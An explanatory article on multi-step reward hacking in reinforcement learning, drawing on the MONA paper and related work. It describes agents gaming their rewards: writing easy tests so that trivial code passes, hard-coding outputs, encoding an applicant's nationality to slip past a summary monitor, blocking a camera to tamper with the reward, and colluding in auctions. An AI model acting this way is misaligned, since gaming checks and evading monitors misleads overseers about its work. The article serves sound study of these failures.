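# Multi-step reward hacking in reinforcement learning

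## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained and scored

Multi-step reward hacking is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained a coding agent that wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The agent learned to write correct but very easy tests and then trivial code that passed them, so its score rose while its programs did badly on the actual problem.

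### States, actions and rewards

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened, and the cycle repeats. For a robot in a maze, the state might be its position, the action a move to a neighbouring square, and the reward −1 for every move until it gets out, so shorter routes score higher.

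A step is what the agent does between one response (or reward) from the environment and the next. An episode is one complete attempt at the task; in the maze, it runs from the starting square to the exit. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually involves chance, so in a given state the agent might go left 70% of the time and right 30%, and training changes these probabilities.

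The score for a whole episode is the return, the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If $r_t$ is the reward after step $t$ and the episode has $T$ steps, the discounted return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T.$$

With γ = 0.9, a three-step episode with rewards 2, 0 and 10 has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. An episode with rewards 5, 2 and 1 has a return of 5 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 7.61, so the first episode scores higher, even though its total was much lower after two steps. The ranking depends on γ. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the second episode scores higher. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.7.

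The policy and the environment both involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. Researchers therefore compare policies by expected return, $J(\pi)$, which is the average return of a policy $\pi$ over many episodes.

Training runs the policy many times and makes the actions that led to above-average returns more likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that is common for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely, regardless of how the answer earned its reward. If two answers out of four earn 1 and the others earn 0, the average and the standard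 deviation are both 0.5, so the rewarded answers get +1 and the others get −1.

### Language models as agents

A language model with access to tools fits the same scheme. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme for an agent that fixes software bugs. The state is the task description plus every tool call and its output so far. An action is the next tool call, such as a command that searches the files or replaces a line of code. The environment executes the call and returns the result. At the end of the episode, a program runs the unit tests, which are short checks that the code behaves as it should, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. An episode could last up to 20 steps during the collection of training data and 50 during evaluation.

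How much text counts as one action depends partly on how an analyst describes the task. Language models write in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word, and an analyst can treat each token as a separate action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, does this for a single long answer to a mathematics problem, but treats the model's complete response as one action when the model interacts with an environment over many turns. When a whole response is one action, a task with a single reply is a one-step problem, as *SeeUPO* (2026) notes, and only a task with several turns has later states that depend on earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues likewise end a step where a reward arrives or where the environment responds in a way the policy could take into account, so a page of reasoning that ends in one tool call is a single step.

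Zhang puts episodes of this kind at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one setup on a software benchmark in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward mostly comes at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns zero reward to every token except the last token of the final message. Without discounting, the return of such an episode equals that final reward.

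### The reward and the intended objective

The reward is the number the scoring procedure produces, while the intended objective is what the designers want, which they can rarely write down in full. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers can instead reward winning directly, because chess defines it clearly. Farquhar and colleagues contrast chess with dialogue and general computer use, where it is hard to specify any reward that matches the intention.

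Programs do much of the scoring for language models, by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with a known solution. These checks are inexpensive and consistent, but they measure little of what the agent does. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent can call the same tool repeatedly, or introduce a bug and later remove it, and still receive full reward as long as the tests pass at the end. An agent that writes a careful script to reproduce the bug it was asked to fix, but makes a mistake in the last edit, receives zero reward, the same as one that gets nothing right.

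Human ratings can be used to score a wider range of tasks. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the policy trains on those predictions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this reduces many different judgements to one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise the score by itself. The raters' judgement is also limited, and models trained on it can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear.

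A language model can also do the grading, sometimes from a written rubric. Huang and colleagues used one to score candidate tool calls on how well they followed a recommended workflow, how much information they would yield, how well they used earlier findings in planning, and how well they avoided errors, with equal weight on each. The agent continued with the highest-scoring candidate, and the finished attempt entered the training data only if it also passed the unit tests. Such a grader can assess intermediate work that unit tests don't check, though Wang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a model's judgements can learn to exploit that model's blind spots and biases. An overseer is any person, group or model whose judgement supplies the reward.

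### Reward hacking in words and in symbols

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but that designers would reject if they understood it. The definition includes "if they understood it" because designers who see only the score may be content with the behaviour.

For the formal version, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return by the measured reward and $J^*(\pi)$ the expected return by the intended objective, supposing someone could compute it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest measured return. Reward hacking occurs if there is some other policy $\pi$ with

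$$J(\hat\pi) > J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\hat\pi) < J^*(\pi).$$

In that case, the policy with the highest measured return does worse on the intended objective than some other policy. Li and colleagues state this condition for rewards that combine several scores, by addition or otherwise, and they require it to hold for every policy that ties for the highest measured return. The same inequalities can be written for any measured reward.

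One of their own cases illustrates the condition. They gave a small language model one point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and one point for an answer of under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, the model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. The model trained on the sum of both points answered only "1", in 8 tokens. To see why the model would guess, suppose that no answer can be both short and right, and that a serious attempt succeeds nine times in ten. A short guess then has an expected reward of 1, and a serious attempt 0.9. Scored on correctness alone, which the designers cared about most, the guess is worth 0 and the attempt 0.9.

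An earlier definition, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is less strict. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if neither policy is the best available. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone has a measured return of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has a measured return of 0 and a true value of 2, so the rewards are hackable. However, cleaning all three rooms ties for the highest measured return and has the highest true value, so the stricter condition of Li and colleagues does not hold. It would hold if the reward also subtracted 0.1 for each room cleaned, to account for electricity. Cleaning the attic alone would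 then score 0.9 and cleaning the whole house 0.7, so the top-scoring robot would leave two rooms dirty.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. Roughly, this is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward has one direction of steepest increase in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change of policy increases the return on one reward and decreases it on the other. Almost any reward that people use in practice is therefore hackable in this sense, but the result doesn't show whether training will find a hack or how bad it would be.

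Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive and want a threshold, since a policy that does a mediocre job has not obviously hacked anything. They start from a base policy representing the ordinary behaviour the designers had in mind. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward under that policy, because otherwise it was never a reasonable measure. Hacking occurs when optimizing the measured reward produces a lower true return than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do, but a policy optimized for speed produces longer commutes than the human-like one. This definition is closer to what designers complain about, which is losing something they already had. Its weakness is that an agent that starts out incompetent can improve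 on its base policy and still be hacking its reward.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that these points would reflect progress in the race.

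The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which an agent collects on the way to a goal so that the goal is easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, as they did in this game. Clark and Amodei report that the circling boat scored higher than any normal completion of the course could. The highest-scoring policy therefore does not run the race normally, even though racing to the finish would serve the intended objective better.

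### Overfitting and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking is different from overfitting, which is a failure to generalize, though people sometimes use "overfitting" for both. A coding agent that memorized the solutions to its training problems would score well on those and badly on new ones, and the reward could be perfectly accurate on both. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish the failures by cause and observe that reward hacking can happen even when generalization is perfect. The boat is an example, because it would collect points the same way if it played the same game again.

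Goal misgeneralization can also occur when the reward is correct. The agent learns a goal that matched the reward during training but doesn't match it elsewhere. For example, if every training maze has a green door at the exit, an agent that has learned to head for green doors earns full reward in all of them. In a new maze with the green door at a dead end, it navigates competently to the dead end and earns nothing, whereas an agent that had only memorized its old routes would get lost. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, which fairly reflects how people use the terms, but the two problems have different remedies. Training mazes with green doors in other places would teach the agent to distinguish doors from exits. A wider variety of race courses would do little for the boat if every course still gave reward for targets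 that reappear.

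## What makes a reward hack multi-step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacks. In a single-step reward hack, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it, as the model did when it answered "1" to a mathematics problem. In a multi-step reward hack, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. The coding agent, for example, had to write easy tests before trivial code could pass them.

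### The parts of the definition

"Undesired" applies to the strategy as a whole, so some of its steps may look acceptable. One problem in the coding task was to sort a list of numbers. Partway through training, the agent wrote a test with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and repeated it ten times. Its code then returned whatever list it received, unchanged, and passed all ten tests. The code is wrong, but each test is correct, so someone checking the tests one by one would find no errors. The tests are objectionable because they let the agent pass with code that doesn't sort.

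The hack must earn a high return over the whole episode, so an individual step can earn little or lose reward. In the coding task, the reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. An agent that gave up all its reward for test quality would lose 0.1, but it would gain 0.5 if this let its code pass all the tests instead of half.

Joint necessity is harder to define, because most tasks have several necessary steps. To get its rating for a flattering reply, an agent must both open the message and write the reply, but it would also open the message to write an honest one. The definition is useful only if it excludes steps that are part of ordinary behaviour. Joint necessity then depends on what return the agent would have achieved if it had taken one of the remaining steps and behaved ordinarily at the other.

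### Hard cases

A flattering reply is a single-step hack. If a chatbot tells a user that a weak essay is excellent, the user rates that reply, and the rating doesn't depend on anything the chatbot did earlier. Flattery could still be part of a multi-step hack if, for example, a chatbot spent the early turns of a conversation winning the user's trust, accepting lower ratings at first, so that the user would later give top marks to a wrong answer. Multi-reward hacking, as Li and colleagues use the term, involves several scores for one response, not several steps.

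Hard-coding the expected test outputs is also a single-step hack. The agent reads the ten tests and writes a chain of conditions that returns the right output for each test input, without solving the problem. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), MONA co-author David Lindner said that this sometimes happened in the experiments, and that it can work even when the tests are comprehensive. The second step is therefore sufficient by itself, whatever the quality of the tests. The researchers discouraged the hack by subtracting 0.002 from the reward for every character of code. Ten conditions of 50 characters each would reduce the reward by 1.0, which cancels the full reward for passing every test.

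Writing easy tests and then trivial code is a multi-step hack, partly because of the length penalty. Late in training, the agent settled on repeating one test ten times and returning a constant, which is a form of hard-coding. With only one expected output, the code fits in about 35 characters and incurs a length penalty of 0.07. Hard-coding keeps the penalty this low only if the agent has repeated the test first. Without a length penalty, the agent could get full marks by hard-coding any ten outputs, so the easy tests would add nothing. Hard-coding can therefore take one step or two, depending on the reward.

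The same small cheat repeated at every step is a series of single-step hacks. Suppose an agent answers two customers and adds an insincere compliment to each reply, which raises each rating by 0.1. This literally meets the definition, since the total gain of 0.2 requires both compliments, but reading the definition that way would make every bad habit a multi-step hack. The table compares the compliments with the coding case, using the real length penalty and invented pass rates. It assumes that the agent's honest code is 200 characters long and passes 60% of thorough tests and 70% of easy ones, while a constant passes 10% of thorough tests. It leaves out the small reward for the tests themselves.

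| Steps at which the agent cheats | Return: easy tests, then trivial code | Return: a compliment in each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| First only | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| Second only | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.93 | 1.2 |

Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the gains over honest behaviour from cheating at one step only, and $G_{12}$ the gain from cheating at both. The steps depend on each other when

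$$G_{12} > G_1 + G_2.$$

In the coding case, $G_{12}$ is 0.73, while the separate gains add up to −0.07. For the compliments, $G_{12}$ and the sum of the separate gains are both 0.2. Each compliment increases the reward on its own, so an agent trained only on the rating of each reply would learn it just as well. The compliments would count as a multi-step hack if the agent received a bonus only when both ratings passed some threshold, because each compliment would then add more reward when combined with the other.

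The boat in CoastRunners combines the two patterns. Its laps add points one after another, like the compliments. Within a lap, however, the boat must make many steering movements that earn nothing until it hits a target, and the game responds to each movement, so each lap is a multi-step hack.

A hack carried out in one very large step is still single-step, however long or elaborate its plan. For example, an agent might write a 300-line program in one reply. The program deletes the tests that would fail, runs the rest and reports success. Because the agent receives no feedback until the program finishes, it has acted only once. Such a hack can still be harmful and hard to catch. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that very long or high-impact single steps are also very hard to evaluate. In the post that accompanied the paper, they argue that single-step hacks are typically less dangerous,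 partly because designers can choose steps small enough to have limited impact.

### A single-step hack in multi-turn training

Training over many turns does not always produce multi-step hacks. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulator of phone screens in which an agent must navigate from one page to another. At each turn, the agent sees a picture of the current screen and either clicks an icon, which may open a new page, or chooses "complete" to declare that it has arrived. The researchers trained the agent on whole episodes capped at a set number of turns, for example 12, and the reward depended mainly on the output of the last turn.

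Early in one training run, the agent's average output length fell sharply while its reward rose quickly. According to the paper, the agent was choosing "complete" prematurely instead of learning which icons to click. This is a single-step hack, because one action ends the episode and collects the reward, and no earlier click prepares for it. The researchers stopped it by removing most of the agent's opportunities to choose anything other than "click". Output length then stayed stable and reward rose gradually. A similar fix would not work for the coding agent, which needs to write both tests and code.

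The paper is less clear about why the hack earned a reward. Its main text gives the multi-turn reward as 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, so an agent that declared success on the wrong page would get nothing. An appendix describes a different, four-part reward that would encourage the hack. Under it, "complete" automatically earns the point for accurate coordinates, and the agent can earn two more by mentioning the "target page" in its explanation and using the correct format, for a total of three out of four without leaving the first screen. However, the paper assigns this reward to single-turn training, in which the agent learns one action at a time from prepared histories. The average multi-turn rewards in its stability tests, which rose from 0.39 to 0.75, also fit a scale of 0 to 1 better than one of 0 to 4. The exact incentive in the hacked run is therefore uncertain,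 and the verdict is based on the paper's description of the agent's behaviour.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

These classifications all depend on how an episode is divided into steps. If every token were a step, the flattering reply would be a multi-step hack, because praising an essay takes many tokens and no single token earns the rating. If a whole episode were one step, writing easy tests and then trivial code would be a single-step hack. If analysts could draw the boundaries anywhere, they could classify almost any hack either way, and the definition would be arbitrary.

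Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by ending a step only when the agent receives feedback, either a reward or a response from the environment. All the tokens in a reply belong to the same step, because the model's only new input between them is its own output. After the environment responds, the agent can act on new information.

This difference matters to anyone who has to judge a plan in advance. If the environment can respond in three ways after each step, a ten-step plan has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sequences of responses before its last step, and the agent might act differently after each one. By contrast, an overseer can read a page of text written in one step to the end before it has any effect. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that such branching tends to make several steps harder to evaluate than one step of similar length.

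Designers still decide when the agent receives feedback. In the coding task, after the agent writes tests, the environment returns the problem, those tests and an instruction to write code, which gives the agent almost no new information. If the designers had asked for tests and code in one reply and scored them together, the same easy tests and trivial code would be a single-step hack.

The boundary between steps is more substantial in another of their tasks, where an agent summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it. The agent is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and it sees only its own summary when it decides. Merging the two steps would change the task, because the agent could then see the original application when deciding.

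The definition therefore depends on the training setup, but it isn't arbitrary. The feedback determines the steps, and splitting up the feedback changes what training reinforces. If the agent writes the tests and code in one reply that gets one score, training on that score reinforces the whole hack. If it writes them in separate replies, and training on each reply uses only that reply's score, the reward for the code gives the agent no reason to write easy tests.

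Counting steps is a poor way to compare hacks from different setups, though. A two-step hack made of short replies may be much simpler than a single-step hack consisting of a long program. When Lindner explained to Filan why several steps are harder to oversee, he compared one step with ten of the same size, which give the agent many more strategies for misleading its overseers.

Training can also treat several steps as one block. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, co-author Rohin Shah suggested that one step of a computer-using agent could contain perhaps 100 click-sized actions. If the agent sees the screen after every click, these are 100 steps by the feedback rule. A hack spread across them would be multi-step by the definition, but training on a single reward for the whole block could still teach it. Whether a training method removes the incentive for a hack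 therefore depends on the size of the block, even when the agent gets feedback within it.

### Replacing the later step

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether two steps really depend on each other. Farquhar and colleagues propose a practical test, which they apply to the loan task. They take the summary that the trained agent has written and give it to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the language model from which the agent's training started. The frozen model makes the decision in the agent's place. They then calculate what they call the learned decision advantage,

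$$A = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the reward when the trained agent decides and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the reward when the frozen model does. If the agent earns 0.8 and the frozen model 0.4, the advantage is 0.5, so half of the reward depends on what the agent has learned about making the decision. If both earn 0.8, the advantage is zero, and the summary alone is enough to steer a model that has had no practice at reading it. The researchers found that the agent's hack changed from the uncoordinated kind to the coordinated kind during training.

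The test measures how much the later step contributes, so other evidence has to establish that the strategy is undesired. An agent that writes neutral summaries and learns to make good decisions from them will also do better than the frozen model, so it will get a high value without hacking its reward.

A low value is also ambiguous. Farquhar and colleagues put "single-step" in quotation marks when they apply it to a hack that needs little coordination. The caution makes sense because the reward for the decision arrives one step after the summary, although the agent does all of the undesired work in the summary. An agent trained only on the immediate score of its summary would have no incentive to manipulate the decision.

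The same thing could happen in the coding task if a competent programmer took over at the second step. The programmer's honest code would pass the easy tests, so the advantage would be close to zero, even if the agent had written those tests to increase its later reward. The replacement test is good at detecting two trained steps that work together, but it can miss a hack in which an early step makes a reward available to any ordinary successor.

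### Reward tampering

In reward tampering, an agent changes the process that produces its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or overwriting a stored score. Farquhar and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without tampering, because the game awarded points for targets as its programmers intended.

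*AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides reward hacking by whether the agent exploits a flaw in the reward or in the environment. In the first type, the agent does something that the scoring rules allow but that misses the goal, and designers usually have to revise the reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent bypasses the challenge through a bug or gap in the environment, which designers usually have to repair or restrict. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. In tampering, for example, an agent that overwrites its score uses a gap in the environment, its access to the score file, to corrupt the reward.

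Reward tampering takes one step if an agent runs a command that sets its score to the maximum and the training program then reads that score as the reward for the command. The hack is multi-step if the command only increases the rewards for later actions, because the agent then has to take those actions too. Lindner gave Filan an example of a multi-step hack, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal to make high rewards easier to earn in the future, and Filan compared this to an investment.

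Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid environment where such a plan is possible. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors it and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the tampering route takes 15, their returns are 0.94 and 1.85. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, but if the agent doesn't block it, the episode ends after the first box. The hack therefore needs both the blocking and the later pushes.

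Lindner also described the coding task as a model of reward tampering, since the agent's tests determine the score of its code. This stretches the term somewhat, because the designers asked the agent to write the tests. The loan task is a clearer example of a multi-step hack without tampering. The agent can hide the applicant's nationality in the wording of its summary and then use that hint to make its decision, but the monitor still checks the summary for mentions of nationality, and the scoring program still compares the decision with the same answer key.

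## How training on total reward finds multi-step hacks

In the grid environment, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent can learn to do it only if training connects the move to later rewards. Ordinary RL makes that connection for every action, because it trains each action on the rewards from that step and all later steps. An agent can therefore learn a multi-step hack in the same way it can learn to sacrifice a chess piece for a later win.

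### A two-step example

Suppose an agent prepares a folder of data at step 1 and answers questions about the data at step 2. At step 1, it can sort the files carefully (action A), or sort them less carefully and leave the answer key in the folder (action B). The overseer notices only how well the files are sorted and gives a reward of 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. At step 2, the agent either works honestly or cheats by copying any answer key it can find.

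| Step 1 | Reward | Step 2 | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | Honest work | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.10 | Cheat | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.06 | Honest work | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.06 | Cheat | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Honest work earns less after B because the files are in worse order, and cheating earns little after A because there is no key to copy. Compared with A followed by honest work, switching only to B lowers the return by 0.14 and switching only to cheating lowers it by 0.50, but making both changes raises it by 0.26, so the pair is a multi-step hack. B followed by cheating has the highest return of the four sequences, but B scores worse than A at its own step, so an agent trained only on each step's own reward would choose A.

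### Values that move backwards

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the sum of later rewards that the agent can expect from that state, with any discounting applied. A program that knows all the rules and rewards of an environment can compute these values backwards from the end of the episode. Farquhar and colleagues do this in their grid environment with a method called value iteration. It starts with a value of zero after the last step and then works back one step at a time, using the update

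$$V_t(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(s,a) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. They leave out γ, which is the same as setting it to 1.

In the example, the first update gives the state after A a value of 0.70, from honest work, and the state after B a value of 1.00, from the cheat. The second update then compares 0.10 + 0.70γ for A with 0.06 + 1.00γ for B. B is better when

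$$\gamma > \frac{0.10 - 0.06}{1.00 - 0.70} = \frac{0.04}{0.30} \approx 0.13.$$

With γ = 0.9, for instance, B is worth 0.96 and A 0.73. To make the honest route optimal by discounting alone, designers would have to cut the next step's reward by about 87%, which would also remove most of the agent's reason to prepare for later steps.

The number of updates sets the optimization horizon, which is how many steps of reward count when an action is trained. After one update, the program can only compare immediate rewards, so it selects A, but after two it selects B. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in the grid environment from one step to the full 50-step episode.

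Value iteration doesn't have to stumble on the cheat, because it considers every action in every state. That is impossible for a language model, which could write far too many different texts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, instead trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values from experience. After each step, it compares what happened with what the critic expected:

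$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the agent has always worked honestly, the critic will value the state after B at 0.60. The first time the agent cheats there, it earns 1.00 and δ is +0.40. If the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, five cheats in a row raise it from 0.60 to 0.76. Without discounting, B now appears to be worth 0.82, more than the 0.80 for A. The critic's estimate has carried the reward for cheating back to step 1, where it will favour B even in an episode where the agent then works honestly.

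### Reinforcing every action in a good episode

PPO is a policy gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly in the direction that increases expected return. Zhang describes the simplest such method, REINFORCE, which needs no critic. Its update follows

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that would most increase the probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The algorithm multiplies it by the return $G$ of the whole episode, so the update raises an action's probability more when its episode scores higher. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) first subtracts the average return, so the update lowers the probability of actions in below-average episodes.

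In an example group of four episodes, the agent chooses A and works honestly in two, chooses B and works honestly in one, and chooses B and cheats in one. The returns are 0.80, 0.80, 0.66 and 1.06, and average 0.83. The last episode therefore gets +0.23, which the algorithm applies both to the cheat and to the decision to leave the answer key in the folder. The other episode with B gets −0.17, so B gains 0.06 from the group and A loses 0.06.

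The credit assignment problem is deciding which actions deserve credit for an outcome. GRPO handles it crudely, by giving every token in an episode the same credit. Zhang points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct calls after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. Errors in credit average out over many episodes, but this takes much more data on long tasks. The noise therefore slows the learning of both multi-step hacks and legitimate long plans.

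### When the first step begins to pay

The hack is optimal from the start, but training reinforces B only when the agent's current behaviour makes B pay. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent cheats after B, and suppose that it always works honestly after A. Without discounting, the expected return after choosing B is

$$0.06 + 0.60(1-p) + 1.00p = 0.66 + 0.40p.$$

This exceeds the 0.80 for A only when $p$ is above 0.14/0.40, or 35%. Discounting raises the threshold, for example to 45% at γ = 0.5.

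At the second step, after the agent has chosen B, cheating earns 1.00 and honest work earns 0.60, so training makes cheating more likely however often the agent already cheats. If the agent cheats more than 35% of the time after B, training also makes B more common, which gives the agent more chances to learn to cheat. Below 35%, training makes B less common, so the agent has fewer chances to learn that cheating earns more reward.

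The result therefore depends on how often the agent tries the right combination early in training. The table shows this for a minimal policy with one adjustable parameter for each choice. The policy starts by choosing B half the time, always works honestly after A, and follows the exact gradient of expected return.

| Initial rate of cheating after B | Lowest rate of choosing B before it recovers |
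|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 2% | Less than one in a million |

In this idealized calculation, B always recovers eventually. A real training run samples a limited number of episodes, so an agent in the last row would almost certainly stop choosing B and settle on honest work. Designers can therefore prevent a hack either by keeping the agent from trying it or by changing the incentive. The first is less secure because the hack remains optimal, and the agent can start learning it again if anything leads it to retry the hack.

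In an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, exploration did not produce a lasting hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each earned the difference between its own limit price and what it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both could have done better by taking turns to win at a very low price. During training, they tried several ways of coordinating, such as telling each other their limits in comments or encoding them in the opening bid, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Their rewards rose sharply when they explored coordination, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect that the learning setup, which had long episodes and two agents changing at once, was the cause. The experiment was inconclusive, but it shows that training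 may not settle on a strategy with a higher return even after the agents have sampled that return.

The starting model's habits also affect what it explores. In one run of the loan task, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning the applicant's nationality in its summary. The agent still hid nationality in the wording instead of mentioning it openly. They think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. If so, it rarely produced summaries that mentioned it openly, which the reversed reward would have reinforced.

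Training may still find a strategy that the starting model rarely completes. If a plan needs ten choices and the starting model makes each one correctly half the time, it will complete the plan in about one attempt in a thousand. Training can improve the choices separately if partial progress raises the reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares trained agents with their starting models by the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. If training only made familiar successes more frequent, the starting model should catch up as K grows. The trained agents stayed ahead as K increased, under GRPO, PPO and a third algorithm that assigns credit more finely. This suggests that training over many turns can teach sequences of actions that the starting model rarely produces, although the successes were ordinary ones rather than reward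 hacks, and a still larger K might close the gap.

### The general condition

Let $c$ be what a preparatory action costs at its own step, compared with the best alternative, and let $g$ be what it adds to the rewards $k$ steps later. Training favours the preparation when

$$\gamma^k g > c.$$

Both thresholds in the example follow from this condition with $k$ = 1, where the agent gives up 0.04 of reward at step 1. If the agent makes the best choice at step 2, the later gain is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30, and the condition gives the discount factor above which the hack is optimal. If the agent cheats with probability $p$ after B, the later gain is 0.40$p$ − 0.10. Without discounting, this exceeds 0.04 when $p$ is above 35%. The gain may be negative early in training, and it grows as the agent gets better at step 2.

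Discounting alone does little to prevent hacks that are rewarded long after the preparation. With γ = 0.99, a gain of 0.30 still outweighs a loss of 0.04 during preparation when the gain arrives 200 steps later. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the limit to 19 steps, but it would also give the agent little incentive for honest preparation for anything further off.

The condition applies equally to legitimate preparation. An agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug before fixing it also takes extra time at one step to get a better result at a later one. The training algorithm receives only the rewards, so it cannot distinguish this script from the answer key in the folder.

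### Why a small penalty on the first step fails

Suppose the overseer notices the answer key in the folder and deducts another 0.10 from B. B now scores −0.04 at its own step, against 0.10 for A, but the return for B followed by the cheat is still 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the honest route. Without discounting, the penalty has to exceed 0.26 before the hack stops being optimal.

During training, the smaller penalty still raises the cheating rate at which B becomes the better choice from 35% to 60%, so an agent that rarely cheats is more likely to abandon B before it learns the hack. An agent that has already learned to cheat reliably will keep choosing B. If the overseer notices the key only one time in ten, the penalty must be ten times as large, 2.6, to have the same average effect. A penalty that large might also discourage legitimate actions that the overseer sometimes mistakes for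 B.

Rewarding a good process at each step, often called process supervision, has the same weakness if training still credits earlier actions with later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this combination encourages the agent to follow a process that looks good and achieves a high final reward. If the agent can find a version of B that looks as good as A, it avoids the penalty and keeps the later gain.

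*Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by retrieving facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Each turn receives both its own process reward and the undiscounted final reward of the whole episode. The reward for retrieving evidence goes only to the turn that retrieved it, which helps training distinguish useful turns from useless ones. Under the same rule, with the step 2 reward as the final reward, B in the folder example would get 0.06 + 1.00 and A would get 0.10 + 0.70.

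Changing how the rewards combine can give a low step score more influence. Zhang describes PURE, a method for mathematical reasoning that values a state by the lowest future step score instead of the sum. In the example, A followed by honest work would then be worth 0.10 and B followed by the cheat 0.06, so even the original difference of 0.04 would favour A. This works only if the overseer gives the preparatory step a lower score than the honest alternative. It also requires meaningful scores at every step, because if all steps except the last earn zero, the minimum is zero for every plan.

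### Intention and foresight

None of these updates requires the agent to intend the hack or foresee its result. The agent in the example could choose B at random, cheat at random and receive a high return. The algorithm would then make both choices more likely. Value iteration finds the hack by doing arithmetic on a table of states.

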